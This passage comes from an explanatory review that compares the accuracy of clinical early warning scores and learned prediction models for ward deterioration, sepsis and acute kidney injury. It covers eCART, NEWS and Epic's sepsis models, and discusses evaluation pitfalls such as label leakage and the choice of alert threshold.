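| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 36.3% | 82.6% | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

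At the lower threshold, eCART detected 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations than NEWS did and flagged 41,540 fewer stays. Staff would have had to assess about five flagged patients per deterioration with eCART and about eight with NEWS, but eCART would have given them a median of 22 hours' warning, compared with 31 for NEWS. At the higher threshold, eCART did better on all of these measures, detecting 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagging 4,809 fewer stays.

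The other two learned scores did no better than NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper. At the lower threshold, the Epic Deterioration Index flagged more stays than NEWS and found 370 fewer deteriorations. This matters because Epic's record systems covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022. The ranking may not hold everywhere, since the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and the Vanderbilt one counted calls to the rapid response team, which staff may have made because they had seen a high index. (A score with mediocre accuracy may still be useful: Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study that linked automatic calls from the Epic index to fewer deaths.)

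Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, have a financial interest in eCART, the best-performing score. Both receive royalties on an eCART patent, and Edelson owns shares in AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The comparison could also favour eCART because the researchers calculated eCART, MEWS and NEWS afterwards from stored records, which include later corrections. The Rothman and Epic scores were the ones the hospitals' software had produced at the time, without those corrections.

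### How eCART does on other wards

Calculating a score from stored records instead of live probably gives it only a small advantage. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) calculated eCART both ways for 162,335 stays and got an AUROC of 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live. The gap between eCART and the Epic index at Yale was about ten times as large as that difference.

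eCARTv5, the version in both studies, uses 97 inputs. Its developers trained it on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and tested it on 1.77 million past admissions at 21 hospitals in four other states, then on 205,946 new ones. The inputs with the most influence were the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and heart rate. NEWS uses only the latest measurements, so a patient who was breathing 30 times a minute last night and 18 times now gets no points for breathing. eCART still takes last night's rate into account. Edelson and colleagues think that trends also reduce false alarms from patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as people with an irregular heartbeat.

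On the past admissions, eCART had an AUROC of 0.834 and NEWS had one of 0.766. At similar sensitivities of about 50%, their PPVs were 9.0% and 5.4%. These figures are all lower than at Yale, probably because this study counted every score in a stay (a median of 46) instead of drawing one at random. eCART's lead in AUROC was almost the same in both studies, 0.068 here and 0.066 at Yale. However, the two studies probably share patients as well as researchers, because Yale's ethics board approved both and some of the second study's hospitals were in Connecticut. The second study is therefore weaker confirmation than an independent one would be.

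In the largest of the three hospital groups, with 930,008 past admissions, an older eCART built on logistic regression had a slightly higher AUROC than eCARTv5 (0.812 versus 0.807). Staff there recorded breathing rates less often, which left gaps in the trends that eCARTv5 relies on. However, eCARTv5 reportedly ranked first at every individual hospital, so the older version's lead may have come from pooling the hospitals. eCARTv5 also underestimated the risk of the patients with the highest scores, although its estimates were close for most others.

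### Net benefit

AUROC gives no weight to what a missed patient or a false alarm costs. Net benefit does, by putting both into one figure:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold, the lowest risk at which staff think a patient is worth assessing. A doctor who would see any patient with at least a 10% risk is willing to see ten patients to find one who deteriorates, which means accepting nine false alarms for each true positive. Each false alarm therefore counts as 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, of a true positive.

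In the invented hospital with 1,000 stays, 50 patients deteriorate, and the score flags 40 of them along with 120 others. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.120 / 9 = 0.027, or 27 per 1,000 stays. Flagging nobody gives 0. Flagging everybody gives 0.050 − 0.950 / 9 = −0.056, which is worse than having no score.

Now suppose a learned score flags the same 40 patients with only 75 false alarms. Its net benefit is 32 per 1,000, which is 5 per 1,000 higher because it avoids 45 false alarms. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* warns against misreading such a difference as five more patients found. If the hospital's threshold were 2% instead, each false alarm would count as only 1/49, and avoiding the same 45 would add just 0.9 per 1,000 to the net benefit.

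A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, based on the patients whose predicted risk exceeds each one. Researchers draw the curve next to lines for flagging everybody and flagging nobody, because a score that beats neither is useless at that threshold. In *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19*, neither NEWS2 with age nor a fuller model beat these two policies at three hospital sites when predicting intensive care or death within three days.

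### Two more deaths predicted per 10,000

The Danish preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* (2025) used net benefit to compare four scores for predicting death within 24 hours. The simplest, NEWS-Light, is NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. DEWS adds age and sex to NEWS-Light. The most complex, XGB-EWS, uses XGBoost with vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and a numerical summary of the patient's medical history.

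XGB-EWS had the highest AUROC at 0.932, followed by DEWS at 0.908, NEWS at 0.902 and NEWS-Light at 0.879. Age and sex therefore more than made up for leaving out blood pressure and temperature. The scores were very close in net benefit. Across all thresholds, XGB-EWS exceeded NEWS by at most 1.8 per 10,000 patients, and NEWS exceeded NEWS-Light by at most 1.7.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026 with slightly revised figures and a breakdown by NEWS, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*. The study covers 2,080,765 hospital encounters.

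| Patients | Gain from XGB-EWS over NEWS, per 10,000 | Loss from NEWS-Light compared with NEWS, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | – |
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 | 60.2 |

The learned score helps most among patients whose NEWS is already high enough to trigger an emergency assessment. A ward could use it to decide which of these patients the team should see first, but it would seldom identify a deteriorating patient whom NEWS had not flagged.

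The preprint estimates that NEWS-Light, which omits blood pressure and temperature, would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equal to 98 full-time jobs a year. It loses little accuracy among low-scoring patients, but nurses cannot always tell who belongs in that group without the two omitted measurements. The patient in the worked example, who has a total score of 7, would score only 5 on NEWS-Light.

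### When treatment hides the risk

Staff treat the patients who worry them, and this distorts any test of a score on past records. Suppose a patient has a NEWS of 9, the emergency team arrives within minutes, and the patient recovers. If the outcome being predicted is death, the warning counts as a false alarm, although it may have saved the patient's life. NEWS therefore looks less accurate the better a hospital responds to it. A learned score trained on those records inherits the same error, because it learns that patients with such vital signs usually survive.

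Counting transfer to intensive care as deterioration can make a score look more accurate than it is. A high score may prompt a doctor to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, and the transfer then counts as a correct prediction. Staff at Yale could see the Rothman and Epic scores, and rapid response nurses at four of the seven hospitals received alerts on their phones. The scores ranked similarly with and without phone alerts, which suggests that the alerts did not determine the ranking.

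The Danish researchers used propensity weighting to try to correct for treatment. A patient's propensity is their chance of receiving the treatment, given their record. The usual method is to estimate this chance for every patient, then give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. For example, doctors might treat 80 of 100 patients who have the same alarming vital signs. If 4 of the treated patients and 5 of the 20 untreated patients die, the raw death rate is 9%. Counting each untreated patient five times makes the 20 represent all 100, and the estimated risk without treatment is 25%.

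Weighting works only if the records include the factors that led doctors to treat some patients and not others. If the untreated patients were already dying and had declined intensive care, their deaths are weak evidence of what treatment prevented in the rest. The weights also become unstable when doctors treat nearly everyone with a certain set of signs, because one or two untreated patients then represent hundreds. Weighting probably brings the Danish estimates closer to the truth, but nobody can tell how close from the records alone.

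### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies measured largely different outcomes. At Yale, about four in five of the stays with a deterioration included a transfer to intensive care, whereas the Danish study counted only deaths. NEWS has less room for improvement on deaths, because its designers built it to predict death within 24 hours. *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit*, a British study, fits this pattern. It added blood tests to NEWS for an outcome that consisted mainly of deaths, and the AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.901 in one hospital group and from 0.898 to 0.916 in the other. These gains are close to the Danish one and well under half of eCART's.

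Death within a day is also rare, which limits net benefit, because even a perfect score's net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the outcome. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) cites worldwide data in which 0.06% of patients with a NEWS below 5 died within 24 hours. At that rate, a perfect score could reach only 6 per 10,000 in the low-risk group, so a gain of 0.9 is a fair part of what is possible. With a more common outcome, even a minor change to NEWS can look impressive. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* added only age and sex to NEWS and predicted death at any time in hospital, which happened to about 24 in 1,000 emergency patients. At a threshold of 5%, the new score would identify 15% more deaths than NEWS with no more false positives.

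The choice of measure widens the gap further. Edelson and colleagues reported counts of alerts, and eCART's main advantage was that it raised fewer false ones. Those counts can be converted into net benefit. If a false alarm counts as 1/19 of a true positive, as it does at a threshold of 5%, eCART's advantage over NEWS at the lower threshold is about 58 per 10,000 stays, roughly thirty times the Danish figure of two per 10,000. This comparison is only rough, because a flag at Yale could come days before the deterioration and still count. But it shows that eCART's 41,540 fewer alerts can't be compared directly with the Danish figure.

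The models and hospitals differ too. eCART's developers trained it to predict the same combination of transfers and deaths that Edelson and colleagues used to evaluate it. Danish hospitals use NEWS routinely, so staff were already acting on its warnings, and weighting may not have fully corrected for this. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) suggests that differences in method may also explain why reviews of early warning scores contradict each other.

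For a hospital where nurses spend much of their time answering NEWS alerts, the American result is more relevant, and a reduction of a third is large. A hospital that hopes to prevent deaths should expect much less from better prediction alone. Neither study's outcome counts patients rescued on the ward, although according to *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, the purpose of a score is to find anyone who needs urgent treatment.

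### Scores against bedside judgement

An accurate score adds nothing if staff already know which patients are deteriorating. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how many flagged patients had already worried their nurses or doctors. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* argues that a score has to tell staff more than they can already see at the bedside, or it may only distract them.

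Nurses' judgement can match or beat traditional scores at predicting deterioration. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these scores with the urgency categories that triage nurses had assigned in 361,927 visits to a Rome emergency department. The nurses' three categories predicted death or intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the 0.875 for ViEWS, a forerunner of NEWS. The other four scores, including NEWS and NEWS2, did worse. The nurses' top category included 59.5% of the patients who died or went to intensive care, with a PPV of 16.7%. A NEWS of 7 or more included only 36.3% of them, with a PPV of 11.6%.

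The nurses knew the vital signs and could also see the patient and hear the complaint, so the comparison does not separate intuition from measurement. The category they assigned also affected how quickly each patient saw a doctor, which may have influenced who went to intensive care. Doctors' impressions also seem useful. Sebat and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients in which clinicians' overall impression predicted critical illness with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.731 for MEWS.

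In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on Mayo Clinic wards rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever their worry changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the ratings predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations that nurses had suspected. Nurses with less than a year of experience were right 68% of the time, against 79% for the others.

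The AUROC of 0.92 for nurses' worry is not comparable with eCART's 0.895. The worry figure is based on only 76 transfers, all at one hospital with carefully selected nurses. These nurses nearly always contacted a doctor or another senior clinician when their worry rose to 2 or more, so the worry may have led to the transfers it predicted.

Some of the signs nurses notice are easy to record. Sebat and colleagues studied 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital for whom someone had already called the rapid response team. Eight observations, including laboured breathing, cold or mottled skin, jaundice and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip, predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for NEWS. The comparison favoured the eight observations because 93% of these patients already scored 5 or more on NEWS, and because the researchers fitted and tested the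 observations' weights on the same patients.

None of these studies directly compares a learned score with nurses' or doctors' predictions for the same patients. The closest is *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026), which used 1.5 million pager messages between clinicians at Vanderbilt as a record of their concerns. A neural network trained on the messages predicted deterioration within 12 hours less well than the Epic index (AUROC 0.724 versus 0.773). A model that combined the two reached 0.797, with a PPV of 10.1%, versus 3.6% for the index alone. The messages therefore seem to contain information that the index lacks. But the combined model made predictions only when a new message arrived, and 28% of deteriorations had no message in the 12 hours before.

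Nurses also check a patient more often when they are concerned. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, added the number of observations nurses had recorded over 24 hours to the components of MEWS. PPV rose from 12% to 26%, and sensitivity from 24% to 28%. The data came from intensive care, where staff record far more than on a ward. The researchers also compared a fitted model with a fixed MEWS cutoff, so the fitting may account for part of the gain. A score that depends on how often nurses check a patient can also underestimate risk on a busy ward if nurses don't have time to check.

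## How well do learned systems predict sepsis?

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals run inside Epic's record software, is the most studied learned score for sepsis. Its first version did poorly when outside researchers tested it. The second version ranks patients much better, but most of its alerts are still false. At four health systems, its alerts typically came about one to seven hours before staff acted on their own suspicions, depending on the site.

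### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that Epic fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and its inputs include antibiotics. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12%, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess eight patients to find one case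 of sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that 6 is a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would also miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases the model already missed at 6. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which covers every threshold. TechTarget reports that Epic responded to critics who called the model opaque by saying that hospital administrators can see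 its full formula and inputs.

Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. An alert could help these patients most. But 40% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, about 680 people, also received antibiotics late or not at all. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

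Version 1 also missed most sepsis cases in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. About 31% of visits with an alert involved sepsis, a much higher PPV than Michigan's, but the model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

### What Epic and Michigan counted as sepsis

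Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic used stays that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and put the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used either federal surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes together with signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other. They counted only scores from before the onset.

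Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise. Hospitals and departments bill differently. Clinicians also miss some cases of sepsis, and a model trained on the moment of intervention learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which may be long after it began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that another study of version 1, which used diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83. That result fits Singh's explanation, although the hospitals also differed.

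### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Timing matters more than any other detail of these studies. A score that rises only after a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics flags sepsis that staff already suspect. Version 1 was especially prone to this kind of leakage because it used antibiotics as an input.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such late scores. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, it took the highest score from the whole stay, then from two shorter periods.

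| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, and a PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the first order in nearly half of the stays. (The 0.62 is weak confirmation of the 2021 result, because both studies used the same hospital and overlapping years.)

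However, the model's reliance on doctors' orders does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information is also available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is 0.06 smaller than the drop for Epic's model.

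Using each patient's highest score may also have made version 1 look worse. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, and most had an order before that, so they had little time to reach a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and those who never had one of these orders had all their scores counted. This could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Even so, these results don't make a strong case that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors much early warning.

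The usual definition of onset adds to the problem because patients meet it late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians answering a survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than clinicians on a busy ward. But if the survey answers are even roughly right, a model that warns four hours before Sepsis-3 onset may still warn later than a good doctor would act.

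### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, and can be refitted to each health system's past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems just after each had switched it on. All four had refitted the model first, so the study cannot show how well it works without refitting. For each system, the researchers set the threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

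| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
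| Median warning before that order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The PPV of 13% to 26% is calculated per encounter, whereas the 24 to 69 alerts per case come from checking every score against what happened in the next four hours. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off dozens of alerts. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but does not make each one more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUROC also fell, from 0.86 to 0.62, when every score was judged.

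Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. Some patients met the sepsis criteria in that hour and therefore never had a valid score beforehand. The researchers excluded them, so the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases. When all sepsis cases are counted, sensitivity is about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

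Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same encounters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and its PPV from 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, but its AUROCs are generally lower than those published for some other systems, such as COMPOSER and TREWS.

Comparing version 2's 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 2021 study covered hospitalised patients, whereas the new one also includes emergency patients who went home. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter lasted about five hours. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis, so including many such patients raises the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They found an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters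 but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

Sepsis models rank patients least accurately in the settings with the sickest patients. Version 2 did worst at Michigan and Oregon, which take complex referrals and where more than half of sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, Version 1 also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When Dutta and colleagues judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

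### Why a hospital cannot copy another's threshold

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Emory would have caught more sepsis with Michigan's threshold, but raised many more false alarms. The same score can correspond to different risks at different health systems because scores are not percentage risks and each system refits the model to its own records.

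A single threshold may not suit a whole health system. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The threshold of 9 flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 11.4%. A hospital therefore has to choose its thresholds using data from its own recent patients, and probably needs to check them for each type of ward.

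Thresholds can also go out of date, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

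Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. This explains part of the higher share of patients flagged, but not the rise in the total number of alerts. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 patient. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in how often it flagged them. If so, the alert threshold was no longer suitable after the mix of patients changed, even though the model still ranked them about as well.

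### Does version 2 get there before the clinicians?

Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before Sepsis-3 onset or the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, whichever came first. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas version 1's had fallen to the level of guessing in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Among the cases that version 2 caught, the median warning before the clinicians' first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Emory's warning may have been short partly because half of its sepsis cases met the criteria within four hours of arrival.

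Median warnings of an hour or two may be enough to start antibiotics sooner, but warning times varied widely. In at least a quarter of the cases that version 2 caught at Oregon, it gave essentially no warning before the first order. An order is also a late sign of suspicion, because a nurse may have been worried for an hour before a doctor ordered anything, and that worry would not appear in the record.

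The live alerts could also have affected the results. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders count toward the Sepsis-3 criteria for sepsis. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, and all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. For Sepsis-3, accuracy did not drop when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, however, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model remained accurate before clinical recognition, but the lactate result is hard to reconcile with this, especially as lactate was so often the first order in the Michigan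 data. AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same lactate restriction, which suggests that sepsis was more common in this part of the analysis and that the patients were not directly comparable. Version 2 also uses medications and procedures as inputs, as before, so some of its accuracy could come from clinicians' decisions.

### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues also checked the same patients' scores against three definitions of sepsis. They had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research. SEP-1, which the American government uses to judge hospitals' quality, requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

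| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Version 2 has its highest AUROC under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its highest AUPRC and PPV under Sepsis-3. Much of this disagreement arises because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many encounters as sepsis, which makes any given alert more likely to be right. The AUPRC of 0.16 under SEP-1 is about 13 times what random guessing would give, compared with about 8 times for the 0.24 under Sepsis-3.

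Published accuracy figures for two sepsis models are hard to compare unless both studies used the same definition of sepsis. Epic and the Michigan researchers used different definitions and onset times in 2021, so their figures could hardly have matched. Under all three definitions in this study, most alerts were false at any practical threshold. Even at very high scores, which few patients reached, PPV never exceeded 50%.

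### A test for patients who may already have sepsis

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, works more like a laboratory test than an alarm. A clinician orders it for a patient with a suspected serious infection, and it gives one result whether the risk is high or low. In the studies, patients counted as having a suspected infection if a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The score uses up to 22 inputs, including vital signs, routine blood tests and two proteins that rise with infection or inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. From these, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. In 2024 the score became the first AI tool for sepsis authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

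Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, tested the tool on 698 patients from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. Clinicians reviewed the records to decide who had sepsis, and the tool's AUROC against their decisions was 0.81. Its score puts patients into four bands.

| Risk band | Patients | Share with sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
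|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 157 | 12.7% | 0.5 |
| High | 276 | 36.6% | 2.1 |
| Very high | 33 | 69.7% | 8.3 |

Multiplying the odds of sepsis before a test by the result's likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. In this study 21.6% of patients had sepsis, which is odds of 0.28 to 1. A very high result has a likelihood ratio of 8.3, which raises the odds to 2.3 to 1, or a risk of about 70%. At a hospital where only 5% of the patients tested had sepsis, the same result would mean a risk of about 30%, if the ratio stayed the same.

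The ImmunoScore has a lower AUROC (0.81) than version 2 of the Epic model (0.89), but that does not make it worse. Everyone who takes the ImmunoScore test already has a suspected infection, so its AUROC is not raised by easy comparisons with healthy patients. Sepsis is also much more common in this group, which raises the test's PPV. However, the test cannot find patients whose infection nobody suspects.

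The ImmunoScore diagnoses sepsis as well as predicting it. Its AUROC was 0.84 for sepsis that was already present and 0.76 for sepsis that developed over the next 24 hours. The second figure is closer to a measure of early warning, but it is based on only 52 patients.

In a larger comparison of 6,027 patients at seven hospitals, the ImmunoScore had an AUROC of 0.82 for sepsis, against 0.72 for SOFA, 0.70 for procalcitonin alone and 0.69 for NEWS. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Prenosis, report these results in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. They did not compare the ImmunoScore with the Epic model or any other learned score. The FDA's authorisation covers a fixed model, so hospitals cannot refit it as they can version 2 of the Epic model. This makes results easier to compare between hospitals,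 though the AUROC still ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the seven.

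## How well do learned systems predict acute kidney and lung injury?

Learned scores can identify many patients who will develop acute kidney injury (AKI) in the next two days. They are often less accurate at a new hospital, and some of their accuracy comes from creatinine readings that already nearly meet the definition of AKI. Acute lung injury is harder to study because ward records rarely contain the measurements needed to diagnose it. A score for lung injury may be predicting a doctor's decision to start breathing support rather than the injury itself.

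### Why creatinine is a late signal

Acute kidney injury (AKI) complicates 10 to 20% of hospital admissions, and doctors could prevent a substantial share of cases by acting early (Cao, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, 2024). But a patient's creatinine can stay nearly normal for hours after the kidneys stop filtering. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues cite estimates that serious damage begins about 48 hours before diagnosis.

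KDIGO grades AKI by how far creatinine rises. Stage 1 is the minimum rise that counts as AKI, stage 2 is at least double the patient's usual level, and stage 3 is at least triple the usual level, a level of 4.0 mg/dl (354 µmol/l), or the start of dialysis. Staff first recognise many cases at stage 2 or 3, according to *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*. The Acute Dialysis Quality Initiative, an international group of kidney specialists, recommends forecasting AKI 48 to 72 hours ahead so that doctors have time to change treatment.

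### Who counts as having kidney injury

Researchers apply the KDIGO definition of acute kidney injury in different ways. All 11 earlier prediction studies that Cao tabulates left out the urine criterion, usually because ward records of urine output are patchy. In those studies, a patient who passes very little urine but has steady creatinine therefore counts as having no kidney injury. Lee and colleagues say in one place that their definition includes urine output and in another that it uses creatinine alone.

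Researchers also have to estimate the patient's usual creatinine level. For veterans, Cao used the average of outpatient tests from the previous year and, if there were none, a test from the week before admission or the first one in hospital. If a patient arrives with damaged kidneys and no earlier tests, that first result is already high, so the rule can miss the injury.

Lee and colleagues instead compared each creatinine result with the lowest value of the previous 48 hours. If a patient's creatinine climbs by 10 µmol/l a day from a usual level of 80, it reaches 120 on the fourth day. That is 1.5 times the usual level and counts as AKI under KDIGO. But it never rises by more than 20 µmol/l in 48 hours, so the 48-hour comparison would not count it as AKI.

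These choices may partly explain why reported AKI rates vary so widely. AKI developed in 16.1% of Michigan hospital stays and 10.4% of veterans' stays in Cao's data, but Lauritsen and colleagues found it in only 0.75% of Danish admissions. Danish patients may well have been healthier, but a difference of more than tenfold suggests that the Danish label missed many cases.

### The Veterans Affairs model

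In 2019, Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a model that became the benchmark for later work. It was a recurrent neural network trained on the records of 703,782 veterans. Every six hours, it estimated each inpatient's risk of acute kidney injury (AKI) within the next 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.921. It predicted 55.8% of AKI episodes, and 90.2% of those in which the patient later needed dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one.

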